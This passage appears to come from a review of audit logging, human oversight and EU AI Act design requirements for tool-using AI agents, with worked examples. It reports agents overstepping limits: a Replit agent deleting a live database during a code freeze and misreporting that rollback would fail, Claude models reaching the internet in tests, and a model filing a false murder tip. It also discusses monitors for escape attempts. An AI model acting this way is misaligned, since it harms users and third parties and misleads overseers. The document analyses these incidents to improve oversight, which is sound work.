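The first is a scan of six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents the scanner, which reads code and configuration files without running them. On the paper's own set of 42 known flaws, the scanner found 40 and raised 6 false alarms.

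The paper acknowledges that these findings are proxies for auditability. It argues that security is a prerequisite, because a system that doesn't check its tools' inputs can't produce trustworthy records. This is plausible when an attacker could use the flaw to reach the log. But a refund tool could accept dangerous input and still record every call accurately, and a perfectly secure agent might keep no log. Counting how many of the six projects record approvals would have been a direct measurement.

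The count of 617 could also be higher than the number of real flaws because of false alarms, although the paper calls the scan a "lower bound". Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. In a separate scan of the assistant platform OpenClaw with a later version of the scanner, automatic sorting labelled 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because the platform deliberately gives its extensions broad privileges. *AgentLens* (2026) notes that a suspicious pattern in code may be impossible to trigger in a real run, and reports that the scanner produced no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a tool for building agents.

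#### Enforcement

The second piece of evidence comes from tests of a firewall and audit layer that *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes. The layer sits between the model's request for a tool and the tool itself. It allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. In the tests that Nian and colleagues report, it blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had chosen. It added 8.3 milliseconds to a call at the median and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, which is negligible when a model takes at least a second to respond.

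The layer wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). These false alarms could be a bigger problem for the refund shop than the delay. If a claim takes ten tool calls and the errors are independent, about 11% of honest claims would trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.988¹⁰). The harmless calls included database queries and file reads, so the rate for refunds could be quite different. The 8.3 milliseconds cover only the software's work, not the time a held payment waits for an employee.

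Other prototypes also suggest that the checks themselves take little time. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* took about 174 microseconds to run all its checks on a request with one tool call, though this was measured on a single laptop.

A layer that monitors tool calls can still miss the cause of a failure. Suppose the customer writes that she doesn't want store credit. Later, the harness replaces the older messages with a summary that leaves this out, and the agent issues store credit. The log of tool calls is complete, but it doesn't show why the model no longer had her instruction. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the harness to record every transfer of information, including summaries, writes to memory and returns to an earlier state. They tested this on 240 runs, half with planted faults. Their full records identified the exact step at fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with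 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. They designed both the records and the faults, so the gap may be smaller in practice. They also warn that finding the technical cause of a failure does not settle legal or organisational responsibility.

An architect can go further and make the record part of how the agent acts. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design in which ordinary agents can only propose changes. A single "meta-agent" can read the state of the whole system, checks each proposal against fixed rules and makes every change itself. Each decision adds exactly one entry to an append-only log, and rejections are logged with their reasons. Sterling proves these properties mathematically for the design, but the software around it could still have bugs.

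In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one tries to spend $45,000 while the other tries to spend $60,000. Each payment is acceptable alone, but together they exceed the budget, and only something with access to both payments can stop the second. The ten refunds of $190 were a similar problem. The meta-agent would have stopped them if somebody had written a rule limiting the total paid to one customer. If the only rule was the $200 threshold, it would have approved all ten and recorded them perfectly. Sterling accepts that the system also enforces badly specified rules.

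#### Recovery

The third piece of evidence concerns text separated from its log, for example when someone copies an agent's report into an email. In *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds the keys can test which agent's pattern best fits each passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent, compared with 74% to 84% for existing watermarking methods adapted to the same task.

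Finding out which agent caused a failure is much harder. With the agents' names removed from the transcripts, the method identified the responsible agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% without it. Even with the names intact, the same procedures were right in only 33% to 54% of cases.

The method also requires giving the agents keys beforehand, and heavy rewriting of the text weakens the signal. Nian, Cao and colleagues do not cover deliberate forgery. In the refund agent's case, an auditor might learn which of several agents wrote the email to the customer, but not whether anyone had approved the credit, because the email's word choices do not record that.

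#### What the three pieces add up to

The three tools come from overlapping groups of researchers. Yue Zhao and Yi Nian both co-wrote *Auditable Agents*, and Zhao also co-wrote all three tool papers and Nian two of them. Nian and colleagues disclose this and welcome replication by others. They also tested each tool separately, on different systems, and nobody has yet used the whole framework to audit one deployed agent from start to finish. The results are good evidence that protected records can be kept with acceptable overhead, but they don't show that an auditor who had those records would reach the right verdict.

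### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues also propose a short disclosure form, the Auditability Card, for papers, benchmarks and agent frameworks to include. It has one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about missing logs. The refund shop's card, based on the invented run, might look like this.

| Question | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| What policy-relevant actions does the system record? | Tool calls, but no approval requests or decisions |
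| Which phases of a run does the record cover? | Research, payment and closing; retries appear without a label |
| What policies can a program check? | Two of four; not the approval rule |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | Always the tool and agent for logged actions; sometimes the customer |
| What protects the record from modification? | Nothing |
| What happens when logs are missing or detached? | Staff can compare payments with the bank's list |

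A buyer would learn more from this than from a statement that the agent "supports full logging". The card is also quick to complete, and a framework could fill in part of it from its settings. The main weakness is that vendors complete the card themselves. The paper's example card, for the AEGIS layer, lists "configurable structural rules" as the policies that a program can check, so a buyer can't tell whether they include an approval rule. A buyer should ask for a sample record with each card and try to answer one real question from it.

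### Objections

Nian and colleagues answer four objections, including that better alignment, meaning models that more reliably do what people intend, will make auditing less important. They reply that many failures come from changing tools, outside services and human approvals. The refund agent supports this reply, since even a perfectly aligned model could follow last year's policy if the harness supplied it.

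A layer that blocks harmful actions can also record actions, so auditing and blocking conflict less than people who would rather spend the effort on blocking suggest. Blocking also fails when nobody recognises the harm in time, as with the $190 refunds.

A third objection is that existing monitoring tools are enough. Nian and colleagues answer that these tools often omit approvals, the caller's identity and protection against changes. This is a fair criticism of current products, but it doesn't show that auditability needs a separate system, because an organization could add the missing fields and signatures to the monitoring it already has.

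Their answer to the last objection, that auditability adds too much overhead or invades privacy, is only half convincing. They have measurements of the extra time it takes. For privacy, they list possible safeguards such as redaction, encryption and selective recording, but admit they haven't established which would leave enough detail for an audit.

### Records of actions and reasons for decisions

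*Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues, 2026), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, proposes using an agent's trajectory to check the software the agent writes. A trajectory is the record of the agent's reasoning output, tool calls, sources, changes and tests. The paper suggests that this record could help reviewers find important decisions that nobody approved, but stresses that it does not by itself establish that a decision was justified or its outcome acceptable.

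One example is a project to move more than a million lines of code from COBOL, an old programming language, to Java. If the new program behaves differently from the old one, the trajectory might show which parts of the old code the agent looked up and what it then wrote. The agent may have overlooked the relevant code, misunderstood it or implemented it incorrectly, and each explanation calls for a different correction. The trajectory can help investigators compare these explanations, but the order of events doesn't prove which one caused the problem. The agent's own account may be inaccurate, and its tests may rely on the same mistaken assumption as its code.

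The paper presents an idea for discussion and reports no experiment, so it does not establish how often trajectories would reveal more than the code, the specification and ordinary tests. Its warning still points to a limit of the five-part verdict, which only compares an action with a stated policy. A signed log can prove that the agent followed the shop's policy, but someone has to look at the coffee machine, the customer's photographs and the policy itself to decide whether a refusal was justified.

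Nobody can examine every decision this closely. Ullrich and colleagues suggest choosing which decisions to examine by their possible impact, how many people or components they affect, how weak the supporting evidence is, how hard they would be to reverse, and how much effort an independent check would take. They don't yet know how to combine these criteria. Even a rough combination would select the $340 store credit for review, because the agent issued it minutes after an employee had refused the same customer a refund. This would work only if the log included the refusal.

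## Turning the EU AI Act's logging and oversight duties into design requirements

The refund shop can choose what its logs contain and which decisions its employees review. The EU's AI Act leaves some organisations less choice, because it legally requires logging and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

Whether the Act's logging and oversight duties apply depends largely on what a system is for. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, and the duties can also apply to AI safety components covered by those laws. Refunds appear in neither annex, so the refund agent is probably exempt. An agent that filters job applications falls under Annex III. Its maker could argue that it poses no significant risk, but would have to document that assessment before selling it, and the argument would be hard to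 make for an agent that rejects people.

### The postponed dates

The duties for systems like the hiring agent were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. According to the regulation, the delay was partly because technical standards were not ready. The regulation did not change the wording of the four articles discussed here.

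Some guidance still has the old date. For example, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an article on deployers' evidence with 2 August 2026 in its title.

If a vendor has already put a type of system on the market when the duties start, the duties apply to that type only once its design changes significantly. This gives vendors a reason to launch early. Many agents get a new language model every few months, and it is unclear whether that would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

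### Four articles and the components they call for

The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, repeats the Act's definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. An employer that builds its own hiring agent is both, so it has every duty in this table. The last column is a judgement, since the Act names hardly any components.

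| Article | Who owes the duty | What it demands | Components that could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its life | Event recorder around tool calls, approvals and changes of settings; register of versions |
| 14, human oversight | Provider, partly through measures it specifies for the deployer | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Review screen, approval step, undo function, stop control |
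| 19, keeping logs | Provider | It keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Protected log store with a retention rule |
| 26, use of the system | Deployer | It follows the instructions, assigns competent overseers, monitors the system, keeps the logs it controls for at least six months, and tells people that the system is involved in decisions about them | Permissions tied to named staff, alerts, a second log store, notices to applicants |

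The Act prescribes outcomes and leaves the architecture to the provider. It comes closest to naming a component in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which mentions a "stop" button, or a similar procedure, that halts the system in a safe state. The architect still has to define that state. If an employer stops a hiring agent halfway through sending a batch of emails, only some applicants will have their answer, and the harness must have a record of which ones before anyone restarts the agent.

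*Article 12* of the EU AI Act also lets providers decide which events to log, as long as the logs help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and supervise it in use. The exception is remote biometric identification, for which the Act sets a minimum list of what to log, including who verified the results.

Article 19, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, covers only the logs that a provider controls, and the European Commission's *Article 26* has nearly the same wording for deployers. An agent's records are often split between companies. The vendor may host the harness, the employer may run the email system, and the model's supplier may hold the record of what the model received. Each could keep its own part for six months without anyone being able to reconstruct a decision. The architect therefore needs to decide early who holds which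 records and how a shared reference number connects them. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers on information and technical access, which is a good place to settle this.

Logs must be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. Data protection law may set a different limit, so the conflict between logging and privacy that arose with Luna is also a legal problem.

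### From Article 14 to a hiring agent

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that reads job applications, checks them against an employer's criteria and emails each applicant an invitation or a rejection. A delivery company that receives 600 applications a day buys the agent. The vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee the agent must be able to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate:

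- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system

The fourth ability covers three functions. A recruiter disregards the agent by deciding without it, overrides it by changing its recommendation before it takes effect, and reverses it by undoing a decision that has already taken effect. An override button can't help an applicant who has already received a rejection. This scenario covers overriding and uses invented figures, and reversal would need a separate scenario.

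| Part | Override scenario |
|---|---|
| Source | The hiring agent |
| Stimulus | It recommends rejecting a qualified applicant because it has misread a foreign driving licence |
| Environment | An ordinary working day with 600 applications |
| Artefact | The email tool, the review screen and the recruiters' rota |
| Response | The harness holds the rejection; a recruiter notices the error, overturns the recommendation and records why |
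| Response measure | Recruiters overturn at least 45 of 50 wrong recommendations that testers have planted over a month, and no rejection goes out without a recruiter's decision |

The main design decision is to stop the agent from sending rejections itself. It writes each recommendation to a queue, and a separate release service sends the email only after a recruiter with current authority has decided. This puts the check at the moment of the tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission should be decided at that point. It also argues that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. Its review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

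A second decision is the order in which the review screen presents information. It could show the recruiter the application and the criteria first, and reveal the agent's recommendation only after she has recorded her own view. This should make it harder to approve the recommendation without thinking, but every review takes longer, so this order is a trade-off point between oversight and speed.

Article 14 allows the vendor to build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the company to carry out. Here the vendor would build the release service and the screen, and state in the instructions how many reviews a recruiter can do properly in a day, because even a good design could fail if the company assigns too few recruiters. Article 26 requires the company to ensure that overseers have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the support they need.

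An auditor would ask for evidence from both:

- the agent's permissions, and a test in which it tried to send a rejection and failed
- the recruiters' names, their training records and their written authority to overturn a recommendation
- the results of the planted-error trial for each recruiter
- queue lengths and review times from an ordinary month, when nobody knew of a test
- rejections that recruiters overturned, and what happened to those applicants

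IAPP's article has a similar list of what deployers should set out: a named reviewer, that person's authority, the trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It adds that an organisational chart is no substitute for these details.

### A reviewer for every action

A cautious company might go further and require a recruiter to approve everything the agent does. The time available for each approval is:

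*t* = (*R* × *h*) / *n*

*R* is the number of recruiters, *h* is the time each one spends reviewing per day, and *n* is the number of approvals per day. If the agent makes eight tool calls per application, 600 applications a day produce 4,800 approval requests. Two recruiters who each review for six hours a day have nine seconds for each request.

With this design, recruiters will click "approve" almost continuously, and a misread driving licence will probably get through. An approval for opening a file also looks much like one that ends someone's application. The oversight still looks very strong on paper, because the recruiters can override every recommendation and stop the agent at any time, and the log shows human approval for every action.

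The design meets most of the requirements listed in Article 14, but a regulator could still reject it because the article requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. The provision on automation bias gives weaker grounds for rejection. It requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and a recruiter with nine seconds may be fully aware of it and still have no time to read. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also considers the awareness requirement difficult to enforce.

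The company would do better to have people review the rejections instead of approving file openings and licence checks. If the agent recommends 500 rejections a day, two recruiters have 86 seconds for each. If a careful review takes five minutes, the company needs seven recruiters.

The company could instead hold all the rejections and review a random sample. If 3% of the rejections were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain at least one error about 95% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). This is a good way to detect a recurring fault, but most rejected applicants would never have their application read by a person. EU data protection law separately restricts decisions this important when they are based solely on automated processing, so sampling alone may not be lawful. The company may have to pay for seven recruiters or give the agent a smaller job, such as sorting applications for people to read.

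### Can a complete log support a legal finding?

Suppose a rejected applicant complains, and the authority asks whether a human could have intervened. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that even a complete, tamper-evident log may not contain the answer.

Janssen considers yes-or-no findings about particular events and how they relate. Let *D* be the finding and *E* the evidence. *E* can answer *D* only if some procedure *f* always gets from the evidence to the right answer:

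*f*(*E*) = the truth value of *D*

This is impossible if two situations produce the same evidence but require different answers. Here is a log of the applicant's rejection by a simpler version of the hiring agent that lacks the release service.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Agent submits a recommendation on applicant 4471 |
| 09:14:11 | User R17 selects "approve" |
| 09:14:12 | Email tool sends a message to applicant 4471 |

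Two different histories could produce these three entries. In the first, R17 is a recruiter with authority to overturn recommendations, and the email would have waited all day for her decision. In the second, R17 lost that authority on Friday, and the system sends each email ten seconds after the recommendation, whatever she selects. A human could intervene only in the first. Signing the log would not show which history occurred, because every entry is true in both.

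Janssen concludes that the record needs two more features. The first is typing, which connects an event to the relevant legal category. For example, nothing in this log marks the message as a rejection. The second is the relation on which the finding depends, which here means R17's authority at 09:14 and whether the email was waiting for her.

The same reasoning applies to information that moves between agents. In Janssen's example, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and another is allowed to message a trading desk. Suppose the delivery company has one agent that reads health forms and another that scores applications. The log could show that each stayed within its permissions, but not whether a health condition influenced a score. To establish that, the harness would have to record the source of each piece of the scoring agent's input. That record would still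 not capture information passed on by a manager who read a form on one screen and typed a note on another.

The argument is sound but nearly true by definition, like the earlier result that an auditor can't check a policy when the log lacks a field the policy depends on. Its importance in practice depends on how little real logs record. Janssen assumes a bare log that records only what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it, and concedes that the criterion may be trivial if deployed systems already record more. An auditor can also use other sources, since the company's personnel system may show when R17 lost her authority and the agent's settings may reveal the ten-second timer. This works only if the log identifies R17 and the version of the settings in force, so an architect could meet much of the criterion by including two reference numbers in each log entry.

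Janssen plans an experiment in which three panels of experts would judge the same cases. One panel would get a plain log, another a log with provenance, and the third a record with provenance and legal types. If the panel with the plain log did as well as the panel with the full record, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. There are no results yet.

The criterion also does not measure the quality of oversight. Even with the extra fields, the record would show only that R17 could have intervened and that she took nine seconds. Janssen expressly excludes fairness and non-discrimination because they concern patterns across many decisions. A rejected applicant may care less about R17's permissions than about whether the agent turns away more people with foreign licences. Answering that question would require comparing the outcomes for all applicants by group.

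Sources differ on what the law already requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that where people and high-risk AI systems work together, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for conformance, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. Janssen makes a weaker claim, based mainly on Article 14. The Act's wording supports Janssen's caution, because Article 12 expressly requires logs to identify the people who verify results only for remote biometric identification. A company could therefore argue that other systems need not record who verified their results. An architect should record it anyway, since the company would otherwise struggle to prove that its recruiters had any control.

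### Finding the gaps automatically

Many companies use questionnaires to check their compliance, but these can show that something is missing without identifying the technical fault. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the travel technology company Amadeus, sorts such faults into 20 types.

| Area | Types of gap |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Missing or unsuitable metrics; no acceptance threshold; testing only offline; no live monitoring |
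| Robustness | No defined robustness properties; no adversarial testing; no estimate of uncertainty; unaddressed fairness risk; no monitoring for drift; no fail-safe or rollback |
| Logging | Missing events; missing fields; retention under six months; manual or partial capture; no link to the system's version |
| Human oversight | Measures absent or incomplete; inadequate interface; no timely way to disregard, override and reverse; no automatic alerts; overseers without enough information |

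Their tool first searches a company's answers for phrases that suggest a gap, such as "no automated monitoring". A language model classifies the ambiguous answers, then checks whether any other answer shows that an apparent gap has been filled. A second stage recommends fixes from a catalogue.

The researchers tested the tool on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. The tool found 32 of these and reported eight that the experts had not. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed gaps and false alarms, was 0.831 out of 1. GPT-4o, given the list of types and a few examples, scored 0.533, though a newer model might do better. About 87% of the tool's top five recommendations were relevant, but they covered only 28% of the repairs the experts had listed.

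With 37 gaps, a few different answers would change the scores noticeably. The researchers also did not formally measure how far the two experts agreed. The type of gap most relevant to Article 14 is the lack of a timely way to disregard, override and reverse the system's output. This type was tested at most once, since the paper's text implies one example but its table of test cases shows none. The paper does not describe any of the nine systems as an agent.

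The tool reads what companies write about their systems but doesn't inspect the systems. If the delivery company truthfully answered that "recruiters can override every recommendation", the tool couldn't tell from that answer that they had nine seconds to do it. Its most reliable check, which scored a perfect 1, compares a stated retention period with the six-month minimum. But a company can state twelve months in its policy and have no logs to show. IAPP's article finds that mid-sized companies usually have retention policies but often lack proof that these cover the AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The tool seems useful for sorting many questionnaires before an auditor asks to see the logs.

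### The standards are still drafts

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail that the Act leaves out. Providers do not have to follow them, but if a provider follows one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following a draft standard does not create this presumption.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026. It covers storage, log protection and privacy, and has separate clauses on events that may signal danger or a substantial modification. According to its introduction, it sets requirements for working out which events to log, so a provider will still have to decide, for instance, whether to record how long a recruiter kept an application open. It also calls for continual reassessment of which events to log, which suits agents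 because their tools change.

This draft relies on another unfinished standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which covers the logging of AI systems in general. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version. If that date holds, providers of hiring agents will have less than six months to apply the standard before their duties begin.

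The second part of the series, prEN 18229-2, covers transparency, and the third, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the third part, has clauses directly relevant to the nine-second problem, including ones on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias and cases where a human cannot technically intervene in real time. It also treats disregarding, overriding and reversing as separate functions. DIN accepted comments until 7 October 2026, so the clauses may still change. If the final version requires providers to test for automation bias, that requirement would go beyond the awareness that Article 14 mentions.

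### Rules for uses and guidance for agents

None of the four articles mentions agents. The Digital Omnibus names "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is qualified to examine. In 2026, Singapore issued guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. This guidance covers systems like the refund agent but is not legally binding, while the EU's binding duties on logging and oversight probably don't apply to that agent.

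## What an architecture review would have caught in two agent failures

Two public failures give a rough test of whether an architecture review would help. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a customer's live database on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. A year later, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The scenarios below are reconstructions from public statements and news reports, and their response measures are invented.

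### The deleted database

The customer was Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies. He had worked with the agent for nine days and kept both his app and its database on Replit, according to a Fast Company account quoted in a University of Alicante blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent deleted the whole database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Particle News. Tom's Hardware reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

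The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the "agent in development deleted data from the production database". Development is where people build and test software, and production is the live system. Masad added that this "should never be possible".

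The Stack considered the affair mostly a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for believing the agent about the rollback. The lasting damage was small, but a user in his position needs a way to check the backups without asking the agent that caused the loss.

### Instructions and structural limits

A code freeze that exists only as text in the model's context is an instruction, which makes a deletion less likely but can't prevent it. If the agent breaks the freeze with probability *q* at each opportunity, and the opportunities are independent, the chance of at least one breach in *n* opportunities is:

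1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

An agent that commits a breach once in 1,000 opportunities has an 86% chance of at least one breach in 2,000. A better model lowers the breach rate, but a popular platform gives the agent more opportunities to commit one.

A structural limit reduces *n* instead. An agent in development with no password for the production database and no other way to reach it has no opportunity to delete the data, whatever the model outputs.

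Structural limits can also fail, often because someone set them up wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. An architect should therefore have the harness try to connect to the internet before each run and refuse to start if the connection succeeds.

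Here is the Replit incident as a scenario.

| Part | Database scenario |
|---|---|
| Source | A coding agent working in development |
| Stimulus | It issues a command that would delete production data |
| Environment | The app is live and the user has declared a code freeze |
| Artefact | The agent's credentials, the production database and its backups |
| Response | The system refuses the command, logs it and alerts the user, who can restore the data without the agent's help |
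| Response measure | All 100 staged attempts fail; in a separate drill, a user restores a deleted database within 15 minutes |

The 100 attempts should cover every route to the data, including scripts and administrator commands, because repeating one command would test only one route.

### What Replit changed

Analytics India Magazine lists the improvements that Masad cited. They were at different stages, and not all of them were structural limits.

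| Measure | Status at the time | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic separation of development and production databases | Rollout had begun | Removes the route to the live data |
| Staging environments, which are realistic copies for final testing | In the works | Lets people test changes away from the live system |
| One-click restore from backups | Available, according to Masad | Limits the damage after a deletion |
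| Planning or chat-only mode | In development | Lets users discuss changes without risking their code |
| Mandatory access to internal documentation for agents | Cited as an improvement | May prevent wrong answers about rollback |

Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem to establish what had happened, according to NDTV.

Separating the databases addresses the cause most directly. The planning mode reliably prevents code changes only if the harness removes the tools that make them, because the model may not follow an instruction to leave them unused. Access to documentation gives the model better information, but it can still answer incorrectly, so users should also be able to find the restore button themselves.

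Masad said the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically", which is true only if the agent has no other route to production. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a founder's account reposted on a FreeBSD forum, describes a later case. A coding agent deleted a company's production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, with one call to the hosting provider. If the account is accurate, a single permission was enough to destroy both. A reviewer should also ask whether anything that can delete the original can delete the copies.

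The founder's "confession" and the Replit agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking" are weak evidence of what caused the failures. Models generated both after the event, like the false statement about rollback. An investigator would need the logs to establish the cause.

### The false tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running a test that required it to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about unsolved killings. The model submitted a form saying it might have information about a case. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields blank and wrote, "I recall seeing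 someone matching the description in the area".

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared two days later and groups the company's cases into four categories. In one category, the model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The report says the cases had minimal real-world impact. The false tip had little impact partly because of spam handling that Anthropic didn't control.

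The main design decision was to give the model live internet access and let it submit forms to outsiders. The test could have used saved copies of webpages, but these don't respond as real sites do, so the results would have been less representative of the model's performance in real use. That makes live access a trade-off point between safety and realism. A compromise would let the model read live pages while the harness holds every submission for approval.

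| Part | False-tip scenario |
|---|---|
| Source | A model under test |
| Stimulus | It tries to submit a form to an outside organisation |
| Environment | An automated test on randomly selected live webpages |
| Artefact | The browser tool, the network connection, the transcripts and the incident process |
| Response | The harness holds the form and alerts a named employee; if a form gets out, she informs the recipient |
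| Response measure | None of 200 attempts on planted websites gets through; in drills with a simulated leak, she sees the alert within an hour and informs the recipient within three days |

### Eighty-one days

The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). From 18 July to 7 October is actually 81 days, which divide into three parts:

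*time to notify* = *time to detect* + *time to investigate* + *time to report*

Alerts can shorten the first part, and good records can shorten the second. The third depends on whether someone is responsible for telling outsiders and has a deadline for doing so.

Anthropic found the behaviours in a review that began in July, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Some record of the submission must therefore have existed, but it was no help until someone read it. AgentArcEval's observability scenario measures how complete and detailed the logs are, so a system could pass it even if nobody read the record of a false tip for weeks.

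Reading every record is impractical at this scale. For its separate investigation of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed a group containing a fourth incident.

Real-time monitoring can avoid this delay if it detects the right event. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This would have been the right response to the false tip, but the classifier might not have been triggered, because the test already involved live webpages and the model did not need to escape. A monitor for this case would have to flag submissions to outsiders.

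Anthropic had already disconnected some of its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations from the internet. In October, it did the same for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring stop such behaviour, Europa Press reports. This is a much stronger control than an instruction to be careful, but it prevents the company from testing skills that need live websites. The condition for restoring access would also need a response measure, such as the 200 planted attempts, to define what counts as confirmation.

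### What a reviewer could have known

| Kind of failing | Replit | False tip |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the design | An agent in development could delete production data, and nothing enforced the freeze | The model had live access and could submit forms to outsiders |
| Needed runtime evidence | How often the agent would break a freeze, and whether its answers about rollback were true | Which tasks the model would invent, and whether monitoring would notice |
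| Organisational | Who decided to offer the agent without the separation, and how users learned to restore data | Who had to check the transcripts and inform outsiders, and how quickly |

A reviewer could have found the design flaws before anyone ran either agent, provided the documents or code showed the real permissions. Settings outside the code can make such a review misleading, as the AutoGen pilot showed.

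Hindsight makes these failures look easier to catch than they would have been, because anyone who knows how an incident ended can write a scenario that predicts it. This is less of a problem in the Replit case. Engineers were separating development from production long before they had AI agents, so a reviewer could have recommended that separation without imagining an agent that ignores a freeze.

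The false tip is a harder case, because reviewers would probably have thought of spam or an accidental purchase before a fabricated murder tip. But a general scenario about submissions to outsiders would have covered all three, without reviewers having to predict the tip.

Predicting a risk is also not enough if it appears among 60 others and nobody acts on it. A fairer test would give reviewers the original documents for several systems, some that later failed and some that did not, without saying which had failed. The reviewers would rank the risks, and the researchers could check how often the decisions behind real failures came near the top.

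### How much depends on the model

Fortune reports that Anthropic is also changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. But the company considers alignment training insufficient so far for skills such as search and computer use, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

An evaluator can find out how much cheating depends on the model by testing several models on the same scenarios. One might cheat in 1% of runs and another in 60%.

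The spread in rates would reflect the models alone only if the evaluator ran them all in the same harness, with the same tools, instructions and limits. If each model ran in its maker's own harness, the test would compare combinations of model and harness. A buyer couldn't tell from the rates which setup the evaluator used, so they should ask before using the rates to choose a model. The harness could make a large difference, as OpenAI's hundredfold reduction from changing the harness and system prompt suggests.

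Cheating rates also depend on how evaluators define cheating and how well they detect it. In its tests, the UK AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Deleting data during a freeze would meet this definition, but the false tip might not if the test's rules allowed the model to fill in forms. A low cheating rate would then be a poor measure of the risk of another false tip. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because it uses a language model to check the full record of each run, and that model may miss some cases.

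The combined effect of model and harness can be written as:

*h* = *q* × (1 − *b*)

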